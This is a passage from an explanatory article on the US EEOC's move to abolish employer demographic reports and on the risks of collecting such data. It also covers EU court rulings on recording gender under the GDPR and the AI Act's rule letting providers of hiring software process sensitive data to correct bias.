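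Lucas also doubts that the reports are constitutional. When a government classifies people by race, US courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the classification to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. The EEOC argues that forcing every large employer to sort its staff by race fails this test. Gilbride replied that the test applies only when a government gives people benefits or burdens because of their race, and that a broader reading would also endanger the national census. Other speakers pointed out that the same administration has demanded more racial data from universities to detect discrimination. The EEOC can abolish the reports even if its constitutional argument fails, because the law allows them but doesn't require them.

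Employers may still keep the codes after the vote. The US Chamber of Commerce told the EEOC that many companies plan to keep collecting the information to help them comply with the law, so the federal gender question may remain on application forms, as may the disability question. Employers also gain some freedom to change the gender question. The EEOC had withdrawn an option for reporting non-binary employees in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), and a company that no longer has to file a federal report has less reason to limit Robin to the old answers. But if each company writes its own list, companies will be harder to compare. New York City's audit law also takes its categories from the EEO-1, which is now discontinued.

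### The risks of collecting, and the European approach

Some critics of demographic data share none of Lucas's views on diversity programmes. In 2022, McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve set out the risks of collecting such data for fairness work. Individuals may suffer if someone leaks their data, records it wrongly or uses it for a purpose they never agreed to. Whole groups are also at risk, because companies can justify more surveillance in the name of fairness, spread a crude idea of what membership of a group means, and decide for themselves what counts as unfair treatment of it.

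Marcus told the hearing that population registers had been used to find and persecute Jews. He supported ending the EEO-1, but also warned that being invisible in the data hadn't protected Jews from discrimination.

For job applicants, most of the privacy risk lies in the employer's own database, where an applicant tracking system links each answer to a named person. The EEOC received only totals, and its staff could face a fine or prison for revealing a company's report. Abolishing the federal report leaves most of that risk in place unless employers also delete the individual answers or stop asking for them.

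In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to titles on January 9, 2025, in a case brought by Mousse, a French association that fights discrimination against LGBT people. The railway company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The court held that a company doesn't need a customer's title to carry out a contract for a train journey, since it can greet customers in a gender-neutral way. It left open a narrow defence based on the company's legitimate interests.

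In the Deldits case, on March 13, 2025, the court ruled on an existing gender record. An Iranian transgender man had received refugee status in Hungary, where the asylum register listed him as female. The authorities refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data covers gender identity, and that accuracy depends on why an authority collected the data. It also held that a country may ask for reasonable evidence of a person's gender identity but may not require surgery.

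Neither case concerned a job application, but their reasoning also applies to hiring. An employer in the EU that makes applicants choose a title would have to explain why it needs one. If it records gender to address people correctly, a transgender applicant could ask it to correct a wrong entry. The Deldits ruling helps Robin less, because the register in that case already had a category for the man concerned, and the ruling didn't require anyone to create a new one.

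Strict limits on data collection can make bias harder to detect. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, to process especially sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers first had to establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it after correcting the bias.

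The GDPR's list of especially sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or military service. A company could therefore already record applicants' sex under the ordinary rules, and the exception matters most for attributes such as ethnicity. The exception's deletion rule protects applicants but limits later research. If a provider tested its software for ethnic bias in March, corrected the bias and then deleted the ethnicity labels, it couldn't use them in September to check whether the correction had worked for the same applicants.
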